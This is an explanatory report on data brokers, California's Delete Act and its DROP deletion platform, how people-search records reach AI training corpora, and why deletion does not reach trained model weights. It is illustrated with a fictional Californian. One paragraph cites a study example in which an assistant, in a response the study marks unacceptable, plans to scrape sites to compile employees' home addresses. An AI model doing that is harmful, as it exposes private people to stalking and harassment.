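# Deleting personal data from data brokers after AI models have trained on it

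## What are data brokers, and where can one person's record end up?

A data broker is a business that collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), opens its *Data Broker Registry* with an example in which a broker buys a list of a dating app's recent sign-ups from the developer and sells it to a gym that wants new customers. The people on the list never dealt with the broker, and few would know its name.

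Brokers' records also reach the companies that build artificial intelligence. Some brokers publish records on web pages, which crawlers copy. Others sell data directly to AI developers. According to *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, 32 brokers on California's 2026 registry sell data to developers of generative AI. New laws let people order brokers to delete their personal data. Whether such an order has any effect on an AI model that has already learned from a person's record is partly a technical question and partly a legal one, and it depends a good deal on where copies of the record have gone.

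### What brokers hold, and who can see it

California's legal definition of a data broker is close to the everyday one: a business that knowingly collects and sells to third parties the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.99.80*, exempts credit bureaus and financial institutions to the extent that federal law already covers them. Even with these exemptions, over 650 brokers are registered, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026).

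One of the most detailed accounts of the data broker business is *Data Brokers* (2014), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. In December 2012 the FTC ordered nine brokers to explain where their data came from and what they did with it. Their sources included voter registrations, bankruptcy filings, warranty cards, purchases and web browsing. One of the nine companies had 3,000 data segments for nearly every consumer in the United States. The trade has since grown, and some brokers now offer over 10,000 types of data, according to *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026), an audit of brokers' compliance with California law.

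Brokers guess much of this from other facts. Most of the FTC's examples are mild, such as inferring an interest in boating from a boating license, or loyalty to Ford from two Ford purchases. But brokers also sorted people into groups such as "Diabetes Interest" and "Rural Everlasting" (single people over 66 with little education and low net worth). CalPrivacy's *Personal information and data brokers* also lists inferences about political views, reproductive health and how much a person would pay for a product. In California, these inferences count as personal information, so a broker that matches a person to its records must delete them along with the facts.

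A record rarely stays with one broker. The nine companies in the FTC's study got most of their data from other brokers, and seven of them supplied each other. The agency concluded that a consumer would find it virtually impossible to trace how a broker had obtained a particular fact.

Most brokers sell to organizations. Advertisers buy lists of likely customers, and lenders buy identity checks. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe how General Motors sold its customers' driving data to two brokers, which turned it into risk scores for car insurers. Many drivers then lost coverage or paid more. Such data normally stays in private databases and is traded under contract, so web crawlers cannot reach it.

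A people-search site is a broker's public website where anyone can look up a person's address, phone number or relatives. *Tutorial* (2017), from the American consumer-privacy nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, calls these sites the brokers "of greatest concern" because individuals can use them to stalk or snoop. A search may need only one detail, such as a name or phone number. The FTC found that the results could include aliases, date of birth, address history, relatives, neighbors, divorce records and property sales. Much of this information comes from public records, so people get listed by doing ordinary things. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *FAQ* mentions buying a house, getting married and voting.

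People search was a small line of business, bringing in just over $52 million in 2012 for the three brokers in the FTC's study that offered it, compared with about $177 million for identity checks and fraud detection. But it is the most publicly visible part of the industry. Van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026) observe in *Let My Data Go* that people-search sites are often the first results when someone searches for a name on Google. They also cite a 2025 case in which a gunman who killed a Minnesota lawmaker and her husband had allegedly gathered information on his intended victims from about a dozen brokers. Because anyone can read the pages on these sites, crawlers can also copy them for AI training.

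### How a large model is made

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a collection of text called a training corpus. Image generators learn from a corpus of images. Companies describe their corpora in general terms. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states that the company's datasets contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and that some of the data may include personal information.

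Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is easier to examine because its developers published everything, including the corpus. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a main corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses that corpus in its experiments, reports that roughly 76% of it is web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled websites. The rest is mainly computer code, scientific papers and mathematics.

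In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model practices predicting the next token across the whole corpus. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which an untrained model completes more or less at random. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights.

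During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the actual next token, its error on that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program averages this error over a large batch of text, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the average, moves each weight a tiny step in that direction, and repeats the process with the next batch. For the larger Olmo 3 model, training continued for 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 tokens per weight.

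After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. This adjusts the same weights that pretraining set and turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 first on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by rewarding it for correct solutions. Developers can also use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse certain requests, such as a request for a private person's address. Training the larger Olmo 3 model from start to finish took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialized processors and cost an estimated $2.75 million, and Olmo 3 is a modest model by the standards of the leading companies.

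### One record in four places

Joan Tarrow is a fictional Californian born on June 9, 1968. She lives at 418 Alder Court, Fresno, ZIP code 93704, and her phone number is 559-555-0142. A broker holds all of this and displays it on its people-search site.

Joan's record in the broker's database is a row in a table, which the broker can find by matching her details. Her name alone may not be enough, since other people may share it. This is why Californians also enter a date of birth, ZIP code, email address and phone number when they use DROP, the state's platform for sending one deletion request to every registered broker. Once the broker finds Joan's row, it can erase that row without changing the others.

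Suppose that a crawler copied Joan's people-search page in 2024 and that a developer, meaning the company or institute that trains a model, put the crawl into its training corpus. This is far from certain for any one page. OpenAI, for instance, says that it filters out sites that aggregate personal information. But if the page got through, the corpus contains a few lines of text with Joan's name, address and phone number. The lines aren't indexed under "Tarrow", but the developer can easily find them by searching for her phone number, and then delete them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), an analysis by computer scientists and lawyers, makes the same point that a training dataset can be treated like a database, even though a model cannot. The broker, however, has no access to the developer's copy. If the developer has published its corpus,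 as the Allen Institute did, any number of other people may also have downloaded it.

The weights differ from the other places Joan's record can end up because training doesn't set any of them aside for her. When pretraining reached her page, the model was given the words "Joan Tarrow lives at 418 Alder" and had to predict "Court". The training program then shifted the weights slightly to make "Court" more likely. It also made small changes to the same weights for every other Joan, for other streets named Alder, for Fresno, for the general habit of following a house number with a street name, and for trillions of unrelated tokens. If her details came to 40 tokens, they made up about seven parts in a trillion of the pretraining text for a model like Olmo 3.

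The model therefore has no row to look up. An engineer can read all 32 billion numbers in the file without finding one that means "559". *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technology for AI, describes weights as a "complex mixture of the whole training dataset". Changing some of them to remove one person's details risks disturbing whatever else they encode. Bogen and colleagues conclude that no method can cleanly identify and delete a specific training example from a model's weights. A developer can instead delete the example from the corpus and train a new model, at roughly the cost of the first.

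The weights may still contain information about Joan. OpenAI states that its models do not store or retain copies of their training data, which is true in the sense that the text is not in a file inside the model. But Bogen and colleagues point out that models memorize some of their training data, exactly or nearly so. If a model can write out Joan's address on request, then for her purposes it has kept the address.

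Finally, a person's record can be on a live web page, and many AI assistants can search the web while they compose an answer. If a stranger asks one where Joan Tarrow lives, the assistant may open the broker's people-search site, read the address and repeat it, even if its developer never trained it on that page. The developer's behavior rules may forbid this. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, reproduces an example in which a user asks for the home addresses and other private details of everyone at a company. In the unacceptable response, the assistant sets out to scrape professional networking sites for names and a city's property map for addresses, while in the approved one it declines and offers only contact details that are already general public knowledge.

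Information a model learned in training can look identical on the screen to information an assistant looks up, but deleting the source page affects only the lookup. If the broker takes Joan's page down, an assistant that goes to the site tomorrow will not find it, though it may find the same address on another broker's site. The model's weights do not change, because pretraining ended months ago. Developers also treat training and search separately. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) explains that OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, to gather training material and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search function. A website can therefore block the training crawler and still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

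### The laws, and the question they leave

Two families of law give people like Joan a right to deletion. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), passed in 2018, lets Californians make a deletion request, which is a legal demand that a company erase the information it holds about them, or an opt-out, which only stops the company from selling or sharing it. The Delete Act of 2023 builds on the CCPA and applies specifically to data brokers. Gueorguieva and colleagues explain that the CCPA's deletion right covers only data that a business collected from the consumer, so it is of little use against companies that get their data from other sources. They add that the Delete Act covers all non-exempt information related to the person, including inferences. Brokers have had to process Delete Act requests since August 1, 2026.

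In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a broad right to have companies erase their personal data. It applies to companies generally and has no separate category for data brokers. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the right covers trained models as well as their training data, but Bogen and colleagues call that reading "still very much up for debate".

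The Delete Act suits a broker's database well because it assumes a company that holds records, can match them to a person and can erase the ones that match. If Joan sends her request and the broker complies, the broker deletes her row, and the page that an assistant might have read probably disappears too. But the developer's copy of the page remains in the training corpus, and the model's weights do not change. This leaves open whether her request, or any other right she has, applies to the corpus and the weights, and whether anyone could carry it out if it did.

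## How does brokered data get into AI training data?

A web crawler can copy a page from a broker's site, a broker can sell its files to an AI developer, or someone can steal a broker's database and post it where a crawler may find it. Researchers who have searched crawled datasets have found plenty of personal data, including copies of entire voter rolls, but they have mostly counted things other than people-search pages. Brokers have told California that they sell to AI developers, but the state doesn't ask what the developers do with the data. There is little evidence that leaked databases have ended up in training data.

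### Crawled pages

Much of the web text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied most of Olmo 3's corpus. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit, so a people-search site can keep itself out of the archive. But a site that blocks crawlers today may have allowed them for years. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that website owners have been adding restrictions against AI crawlers since 2023 and that many corpora draw on older snapshots.

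In 2023, the Washington Post analyzed C4, a corpus Google had built from a 2019 web crawl, and ranked some 15 million websites by how much text each had supplied. Two privately run copies of state voter rolls were in the top 100, coloradovoters.info at number 40 and flvoters.com at number 73. Like people-search sites, both sites put public records on pages anyone could read.

C4 shows how personal records get through filters, although developers have since moved on to larger corpora with more elaborate filtering. Google's engineers kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, threw out pages containing words from a list of obscenities, and removed repeated passages. They wanted clean English prose, and a voter record can be written that way. The line "Joan Tarrow lives at 418 Alder Court, Fresno." would have passed, while "Phone: 559-555-0142" would have failed because it has no full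 stop.

The most detailed audit of personal data in a crawled corpus, by Hong and colleagues, examined DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators drew the set from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022 and released it in 2023. They publish a table of captions and web addresses, along with a script that fetches each image from the site that hosts it, but don't distribute the images themselves. People have downloaded DataComp's datasets, including CommonPool and smaller subsets of it, more than two million times.

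Because 12.8 billion images are too many to look through, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% sample, or 12.8 million images, in April 2025. They used character-recognition software to read any text in the images, then ran that text and the captions through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for personal data such as names, addresses and card numbers. Presidio flagged about 370,000 addresses in the captions and 1.4 million in the images. The team did not report these counts as findings because many of the matches were wrong. For example, Presidio mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers. They used Presidio and keyword searches only to decide what to inspect, and counted documents such as passports and résumés only after checking them by eye.

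Hong and colleagues' most careful count is of résumés. They searched their sample for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,770 images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing those that were illegible or obviously fake left 805. The team then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page had the same name and matched on at least three details, such as job title, city or graduation year. This left 168. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, which suggests about 168,000 such résumés in total. Allowing for sampling error, the team put the range at 136,000 to 200,000, and they headline the lower figure.

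This estimate is cautious because it leaves out the 637 résumés that looked genuine but that the team could not match to anyone online, as well as any that the keywords missed. Of the 168 matched résumés, 112 included a physical address, though only 11 of those addresses were explicitly identified as home addresses. The sample also contained credit cards with their security codes, driver's licenses, passports (including a child's) and US Social Security numbers.

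The audit is only indirect evidence about data brokers, though. The team did not look for people-search sites, and 134 of the 168 résumés came from image servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare. CommonPool also takes only pictures and their captions, so an ordinary people-search page, which is nearly all text, would leave little trace in it. Joan's page would turn up in a text corpus built from the same crawls. The audit does establish that private people's addresses and identity numbers can survive in a corpus whose curators considered privacy, and text corpora from the same source probably contain them too.

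It is also hard to know which models were trained on CommonPool. Its curators meant it for research, but its license allows commercial use, and companies seldom disclose their training data. Hong and colleagues note that it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of 5 billion images. The developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B.

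The audit's findings on dead links may matter most to someone who wants a record deleted. Every image in CommonPool downloaded successfully when the curators built it in 2023. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the audit's sample failed. About a third of the failures were dead or broken links, and in another 19% the website blocked access. Someone who downloads CommonPool now will not get those images, but the captions and web addresses are still in the table, and anyone who downloaded the dataset in 2023 may still have the pictures.

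A dataset may link to a copy of an image that stays online after the original is deleted. Hong and colleagues traced one image, a military document showing a Social Security number, to a social-media account in the same person's name. But CommonPool linked to a copy on a different image host, so deleting the original post would not have broken the link. They also describe a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's creators answered that the website hosting the records was responsible, since the creators "are not hosting any of these images". A person in Joan's position could get the same answer about a people-search page.

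### What the filters take out

Developers can remove personal data from a crawl before they train on it. One way is to drop whole websites, as OpenAI says it does with sites that aggregate personal information. If such a filter works, it removes Joan's page much more reliably than a filter that searches for addresses line by line. But someone has to know which sites to drop. Hundreds of brokers operate in California alone, and other sites republish the same public records. Outsiders cannot check how many sites OpenAI missed, because it does not publish its training data.

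Developers of open corpora publish their methods for handling personal data, which usually rely on pattern matching. In FineWeb, a large web corpus released in 2024, the AI company Hugging Face replaced email addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) with dummy values. It left phone numbers in place because the pattern used to find them also matched too many other strings of digits. In Dolma, a predecessor of the corpus behind Olmo 3, the Allen Institute masked email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers, and discarded any page with more than five of them.

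Neither method removes names or street addresses. An email address has an @ sign in the middle and a phone number has a more or less fixed length, but a name is just a word or two with capital letters. A program could delete every house number followed by a street name, but it would also delete 10 Downing Street and the address of every restaurant and hospital. FineWeb's filter would therefore leave Joan's name, address and phone number on her page. Dolma's filter would remove the phone number but leave "Joan Tarrow lives at 418 Alder Court, Fresno", which a stalker could use to find her.

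How well Dolma's filter protects someone listed on a people-search site depends partly on how the broker lays out its pages. A page that lists Joan with several old phone numbers and her relatives' numbers would exceed the limit of five matches, so the filter would discard the whole page. A sparse page with one phone number would stay in the dataset with the number removed.

More sophisticated tools exist, and some recognize names from context, but the experience with Presidio suggests why developers hesitate to rely on them. A tool that produces many false matches in a sample of 12.8 million captions would damage a lot of harmless text in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Hong and colleagues point out that such tools also have trouble detecting personal details that don't follow a pattern. They also mention research suggesting that removing some personal data can lead a model to memorize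 more of what is left.

Image filters have similar gaps. CommonPool's curators ran a face detector over the dataset, and the download script blurs the detected faces unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million faces. In one group of 139 images with captions that gave a person's full name along with their religion, race or sexual orientation, the detector had marked faces in only 119, and blurring those faces doesn't remove the names from the captions.

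This filtering is largely optional. In the policy brief *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, King and Saade (2026) write that the public still depends largely on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily. Among the options they list for lawmakers are rules requiring developers to remove personal data from the training pipeline.

### Leaked databases

Hackers sometimes steal data from brokers. In 2024, criminals posted a huge database of names, addresses and Social Security numbers stolen from National Public Data, a company that sold background checks. If someone copied such data onto ordinary web pages, a crawler could collect it for AI training, and the people in it would have no one to send a deletion request to.

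Leaks are another possible route into training data, but the evidence for them is much weaker than for crawling. Stolen databases usually circulate as large compressed files on hacking forums and file-sharing networks, and such files are of little use to a crawler that collects web pages. The closest to direct evidence is CommonPool, where many of the identity documents were on image-hosting sites. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether these documents came from data breaches or their owners had uploaded them. Even if some did come from breaches, they were single documents and not a broker's files.

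### Sales to AI developers

Until this year, the public had no systematic way to find out whether brokers sold data to AI companies. California's SB 361, which amended the Delete Act's registration rules, now requires brokers to state when they register whether they have sold consumers' data to a generative AI developer, or shared it with one, in the past year. They must answer the same question about foreign adversaries, the federal government, other state governments and law enforcement. Brokers register each January for the previous calendar year, so the first answers, in the 2026 registry, cover 2025.

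CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry* lets anyone filter brokers by these answers or download the full set. The new registry listed more than 500 brokers when the state published it on March 24, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026), and about 570 by May, according to its *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). Stanford HAI counted 32 brokers as selling to AI developers, roughly one in eighteen of the May total.

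*The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, names some of these brokers. It covers the 33 brokers that reported dealings with companies or governments in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Nine of them had also reported selling data to an AI developer or sharing it with one. The table gives the nine brokers' main lines of business and the data EPIC lists them as collecting.

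| Broker | Main business | Data it collects, as listed by EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Brandwatch | Monitoring social media | Personal information, device IDs |
| Clay Labs | Finding sales leads | Account logins, personal information, device IDs |
| MaxMind | Locating internet addresses | Personal information, device IDs |
| Meltwater | Monitoring news and social media | Gender identity, personal information, device IDs |
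| Moody's | Credit ratings and company data | Personal information, device IDs |
| PitchBook | Data on private companies and investors | Gender identity, personal information, device IDs |
| Similarweb | Measuring website traffic | ID or Social Security numbers, citizenship, gender identity, personal information, device IDs |
| Socialgist | Collecting posts from forums and social media | None listed |
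| Warmly | Identifying visitors to business websites | Personal information, device IDs |

None of the nine is a people-search site. Several deal in business contacts or company data, and others in what people post online. A retired person with no social-media accounts might not appear in their files, while a sales manager who posts on forums could appear in most of them. EPIC's list covers only brokers that also reported foreign dealings, so it leaves out most of the 32, and the omitted brokers may be quite different.

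The last column shows what each broker collects in general, and the registry does not show which of these data went to an AI developer. Similarweb, for example, reports collecting government ID or Social Security numbers and reports supplying an AI developer, but it may not have supplied those numbers. EPIC makes the same complaint about foreign sales, for which the registry gives neither the amount of data nor the particular buyer.

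Even an accurate "yes" would show little about training. SB 361 defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system. This covers OpenAI and Google, but also a two-person startup that adapts someone else's model. The question also leaves out why the recipient wanted the data. An AI company might buy sales leads from Clay Labs to find business customers, or use MaxMind's data to work out which country a user is in. It might also license PitchBook's data so that its assistant can look up a company when a user asks about it, which would not require adding the data to the training corpus.

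Of the nine, Socialgist and the two social-media monitors seem to sell the most obvious training material, because they deal in large amounts of text written by people. But this is a guess based on their line of business. According to Stanford HAI's brief on data brokers, little is known about how AI developers might use the data they buy.

A "no" is not conclusive either, because brokers trade heavily with each other. If a broker sells data to a second broker, which then sells it to an AI developer, the first can truthfully answer that it has not dealt with a developer. The registry also does not cover sales by companies that have a direct relationship with the people whose data they sell. For example, a social network that licenses its users' posts to an AI company is not a data broker under California law, at least with respect to its own users.

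### Wrong answers in the registry

The registry also depends on brokers answering correctly, and some haven't. Within three days of EPIC's article, seven of the 33 brokers had written to say that their registry entries were wrong and that they did not sell to or share data with the four countries. Two of them, Clay Labs and Warmly, are among the nine in the table. Their answers about AI developers may still be right, but it is hard to have much confidence in them when the same form contained another error. Other brokers may have denied sales that took place, as EPIC points out, and they have much less reason to correct their entries.

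CalPrivacy responded to errors like these on September 3 with Enforcement Advisory 2026-01, *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). The advisory warns that a broker owes $200 for each day that incorrect information appears in the registry, whether the mistake was honest or deliberate. A wrong answer left in place for a year would cost $73,000, which is a large sum for a small broker but very little for Moody's. The agency says it has already brought several cases over reporting errors.

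In one of the advisory's invented examples, a broker gathers people's locations through software inside mobile apps. It sells information to a startup that says it is "designing the fastest chatbot on the market" and wants the data for a tool aimed at retailers. The advisory leaves the broker to work out whether the startup counts as a developer of generative AI. Under the statute's wording, it probably does if it is building or substantially modifying the chatbot. In that case, the broker would have to report the sale whether the startup trained its chatbot on people's locations or only used them to choose which shops to approach, so the disclosure doesn't establish that the data was used for training.

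Some brokers are missing from California's registry. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025) compared it with those of Vermont, Texas and Oregon in April 2025 and found 291 brokers that had registered in at least one of the other states but not in California. Not all of them were necessarily breaking the law, because a company may have no business in California or may not meet its definition of a broker. But CalPrivacy keeps finding some that are, and its press release *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) mentions more than a dozen recent actions against unregistered brokers. An unregistered broker makes no disclosure about AI and receives no deletion requests through DROP.

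Daniel Ho, who directs the Stanford lab that worked on the compliance study, reaches a similar conclusion in Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026). He says California's rules should in principle let people understand what brokers contribute to AI, but in practice the "disclosures are far from complete". The figure of 32 is best read as the number of brokers that admit they supplied at least one AI developer in 2025, for any purpose.

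### What the developers disclose

AI developers could clarify how brokered data enters their training data by disclosing what they bought. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they purchased or licensed any of it and whether it includes personal information.

The summaries can be very general, like OpenAI's statement that some of its data may include personal information. Elsewhere, OpenAI says its training data comes from the public internet, partnerships with third parties, its users and the people it hires. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report released with the model in 2025, also lists non-public data from third parties. These third parties could be data brokers, but they could just as well be newspapers or scientific publishers. The registry shows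 that some brokers sell to some developers, and the summaries show that some developers train on third-party data, but a reader of both still can't tell whether the developers trained on the data the brokers sold.

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. For private datasets from third parties, a developer can often give just a general description, which is unlikely to identify a broker. But for crawled data, large developers have to list the top 10% of web domains, ranked by the amount of content they took from each. The biggest people-search sites have pages on a large share of American adults, so a developer that crawled one without filtering it out would probably have to name it. A smaller site with Joan's address could easily fall below the cutoff.

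## What must a data broker do when asked to delete?

Joan Tarrow can order every registered broker to delete her record, though she can't learn from the registry or the developers' summaries whether anyone has trained a model on it. A broker that finds her in its files must delete what it holds about her (including its inferences), stop selling new data about her, and pass the order to the companies that process data for it. It does not have to tell the companies that have already bought her record. California's rules don't mention trained models, so it is unclear what a broker must do with a model it trained on her data.

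### From request to match

Joan begins on the DROP website, where the state checks that she lives in California. CalPrivacy's *Text of Regulations*, in force since January 2026, requires her to pass this check before she can send a request and bars brokers from contacting her afterwards to verify it. Besides her name, date of birth and contact details, she can enter technical identifiers for her phone, television and car. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) recommends including the technical identifiers because they give brokers more to match.

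DROP hashes these details before it stores them or sends them to brokers. A hash function turns text into a string of apparently random characters. The same text always produces the same string, but changing one letter changes the whole string, and working backwards from the string to the text is impractical. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check whether they hold the same phone number, without showing each other their numbers.

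Hashing gives short identifiers less protection than this suggests. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and one graphics card can hash them all within minutes, so a dishonest broker could work out the phone numbers on its list. Several people raised the risks of hashing while CalPrivacy was drafting the rules, and some proposed methods that would reveal only the records that both the broker and DROP hold. In *FSOR Appendix A*, which contains its replies to public comments, CalPrivacy answers that brokers need the hashes to screen out people's data in future, and that the agency can take action against brokers who misuse them.

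Brokers must download new requests at least once every 45 days. Section 1798.99.86 of the Civil Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, then gives them 45 days to carry out each request. If Joan submits her request just after a broker's download, the broker could take about three months to delete her data.

Brokers receive deletion requests as lists of hashes. CalPrivacy's *Working with the data*, a technical guide for brokers, describes six lists. Four each use a single identifier: an email address, a phone number, a mobile advertising ID or a television ID. Another combines name and vehicle identification number, and the last combines name, date of birth and ZIP code. A broker must use every list that corresponds to data it holds, unless two lists would find exactly the same people.

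Suppose Joan's broker uses the list based on name, date of birth and ZIP code. It must first put its own records into DROP's format, because even a stray capital letter or hyphen would change the hash.

| Field | In the broker's record | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| First name | JOAN | joan |
| Last name | Tarrow | tarrow |
| Date of birth | June 9, 1968 | 19680609 |
| ZIP code | 93704-2210 | 93704 |

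The broker hashes the four standardized values separately. With SHA-256, the function DROP uses, each hash comes out as 44 characters. In CalPrivacy's own example, the name "danielle" becomes a string that begins with 5dUD1Fgi. The broker then joins Joan's four hashes end to end, in the order of the table, which gives a string of 176 characters, and hashes that string again. If H stands for the hash function and + for joining two strings, the result is:

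H( H(joan) + H(tarrow) + H(19680609) + H(93704) )

DROP has done the same with the details Joan entered. If DROP and the broker started from the same four values, their final hashes are identical, and the broker will find Joan's hash in the downloaded list.

However, a broker cannot detect a partial match. If it has Joan under an old ZIP code or as "Joanie", its final hash will look nothing like DROP's, so it cannot tell that three of the four details agree. CalPrivacy originally proposed that brokers should act when more than half of the details matched. Commenters objected that brokers would then process data about people who had never asked for deletion, such as relatives who share a name and an address. CalPrivacy's *Final Statement of Reasons and Update to Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency switched to an exact match to prevent such mistakes. The drawback is that brokers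 will miss more of the people who did ask.

Joan's phone number gives her another chance of being found, since a match on any one list is enough. But none of the six lists uses a street address. If a broker holds "Joan Tarrow, 418 Alder Court, Fresno, 93704" with no date of birth, phone number or other identifier from the lists, it has nothing to match and can truthfully report that it did not find her.

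### What counts as deletion

Once a broker has matched a person on one identifier, it must delete everything it holds about them that isn't exempt. If it finds them by phone number, it must also delete their address, information about their relatives and purchases, and any inferences based even partly on data from third parties. Some commenters asked CalPrivacy to exclude inferences from this requirement, but the agency refused.

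Under CalPrivacy's regulations, a broker can delete personal information by permanently erasing it, deidentifying it or aggregating it. A broker that chooses erasure must also erase the information from backups, but it can wait until it restores a backup or uses it commercially. Deidentifying means changing the data so that nobody could reasonably link it to Joan. The CCPA, whose definitions apply here, also requires the company to promise publicly not to reidentify anyone. Aggregating means combining her data into figures about a group, such as the number of homeowners in her ZIP code.

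This definition lets some of Joan's data remain available for AI training. Suppose the broker replaces her row with one that describes a homeowner in her late fifties in Fresno. If nobody can reasonably link the new row to her, it is no longer personal information, and the broker can sell it to an AI developer or train on it. A model trained on it could not learn where Joan lives, so she may not mind. But removing only her name would not be enough, because a row that still had her sex, ZIP code and exact date of birth would probably identify her. That combination is unique for most Americans.

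The broker must also keep Joan's data out of its products in future. To do this, it keeps a suppression list, a minimal record of who has asked for deletion, which it may not use for anything else. It must check newly collected records against this list before it sells or shares them, and delete any new data about her at least every 45 days. If it found nothing about her at first, it must keep the hashes from DROP, since it has no other way to recognize her later. CalPrivacy rejected a proposal to stop brokers from reacquiring deleted data.

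Joan can look up what each broker did. Apart from "pending", she will see one of four results.

| Status | What happened | What the broker may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Record deleted | The broker matched her and deleted her non-exempt data | Exempt data, and her entry on the suppression list |
| Record opted out of sale | Her identifier matched several people | All of her data, which it may no longer sell or share |
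| Record exempted | The broker matched her, but all of her data was exempt | All of her data |
| Record not found | No identifier matched | Any data it holds under details that did not match |

A broker marked "Record deleted" may therefore still be publishing part of her record. A commenter asked CalPrivacy to make brokers name the exemptions they rely on, and the agency answered that it might revisit the question after DROP launched.

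An opt-out is most likely when people share an identifier. If the broker also lists Joan's husband under 559-555-0142, it cannot tell from the number alone which of them made the request, so it must stop selling both records but can keep them.

### A model the broker trained itself

During the rulemaking, someone asked CalPrivacy about brokers that train AI models on personal information they will later have to delete. CalPrivacy replied that the proposed rules did not cover the matter and that it looked forward to working on future policy. The final regulations do not mention trained models, so what brokers must do about them is a matter of interpretation.

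Suppose Joan's broker has trained a model to predict which homeowners will sell soon and used it to give her a score of 0.8. Her row in the training file is an ordinary record, so the broker must delete it and cannot use it to train the next version. Her score is an inference, so the broker must delete it too. The model's weights are harder to classify.

The broker could argue that it does not have to change the model's weights. Its duty covers personal information in its records that is associated with a matched identifier, and the weights contain no phone number to hash and match. Aggregating data also counts as deleting it, and a model that reduces data on a million homeowners to a few hundred weights resembles an aggregate.

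This argument is much weaker for a language model. If the broker trains a chatbot on its people-search files and the chatbot can output Joan's address, her data is neither deidentified nor aggregated. The regulations require a broker that chooses erasure to erase the data from its "existing systems", and a chatbot running on its servers is presumably one of them. The broker's obligation would then depend largely on whether the law treats the model itself as containing personal information.

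CalPrivacy is now revising the regulations, and its August draft, *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), gives some support to the broader reading. It would make brokers check all data containing an identifier, however they store it, and would have auditors look at systems that hold derived data such as inferences and profiles. But the draft doesn't mention trained models either, and a broker could reasonably take "derived data" to mean the scores and categories in its database.

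The rules also seem to let a broker train on Joan's data in some cases after her request. If the broker only has to opt her out, it must not sell or share her record, but the DROP rules don't expressly stop it from using the record in-house. The same appears to be true of data it buys about her later, until the next deletion is due.

### Service providers and buyers

The Delete Act extends Joan's request to a broker's service providers and contractors, the companies that process data on its behalf. If the broker hired an AI company to build its chatbot, it must direct that company to delete her data. But if the broker sold the AI company a file containing her data, and the company used it to train its own model, the company is a buyer and the broker does not have to tell it about her request.

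Several commenters wanted CalPrivacy to close this gap by requiring or at least allowing brokers to forward requests to other businesses. CalPrivacy answered that brokers should not share information about a request with companies that don't act on their behalf, and that any company that is itself a broker would be subject to DROP anyway. The privacy argument is reasonable, because a list of people who want brokers to delete their data is itself sensitive. But an AI developer that buys personal data without reselling it is not a broker, so Joan's request never reaches it.

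The CCPA goes further. Under section 1798.105(c), a business that receives a deletion request must also tell every third party to which it sold or shared the person's data to delete it, unless notifying them proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort (*California Consumer Privacy Act*, Greenberg Traurig's copy of the statute).

That duty probably does not help Joan against a broker. It applies to requests under the CCPA's deletion right, which covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. CalPrivacy treats DROP requests as separate, and maintains that people can delete information collected from other sources only through DROP. So if Joan gives a shop her phone number and the shop sells it, the shop must notify the buyer if she asks the shop to delete it. But if the buyer is a broker that never dealt with Joan, and it resells the number, it probably has no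 duty to notify its own buyers.

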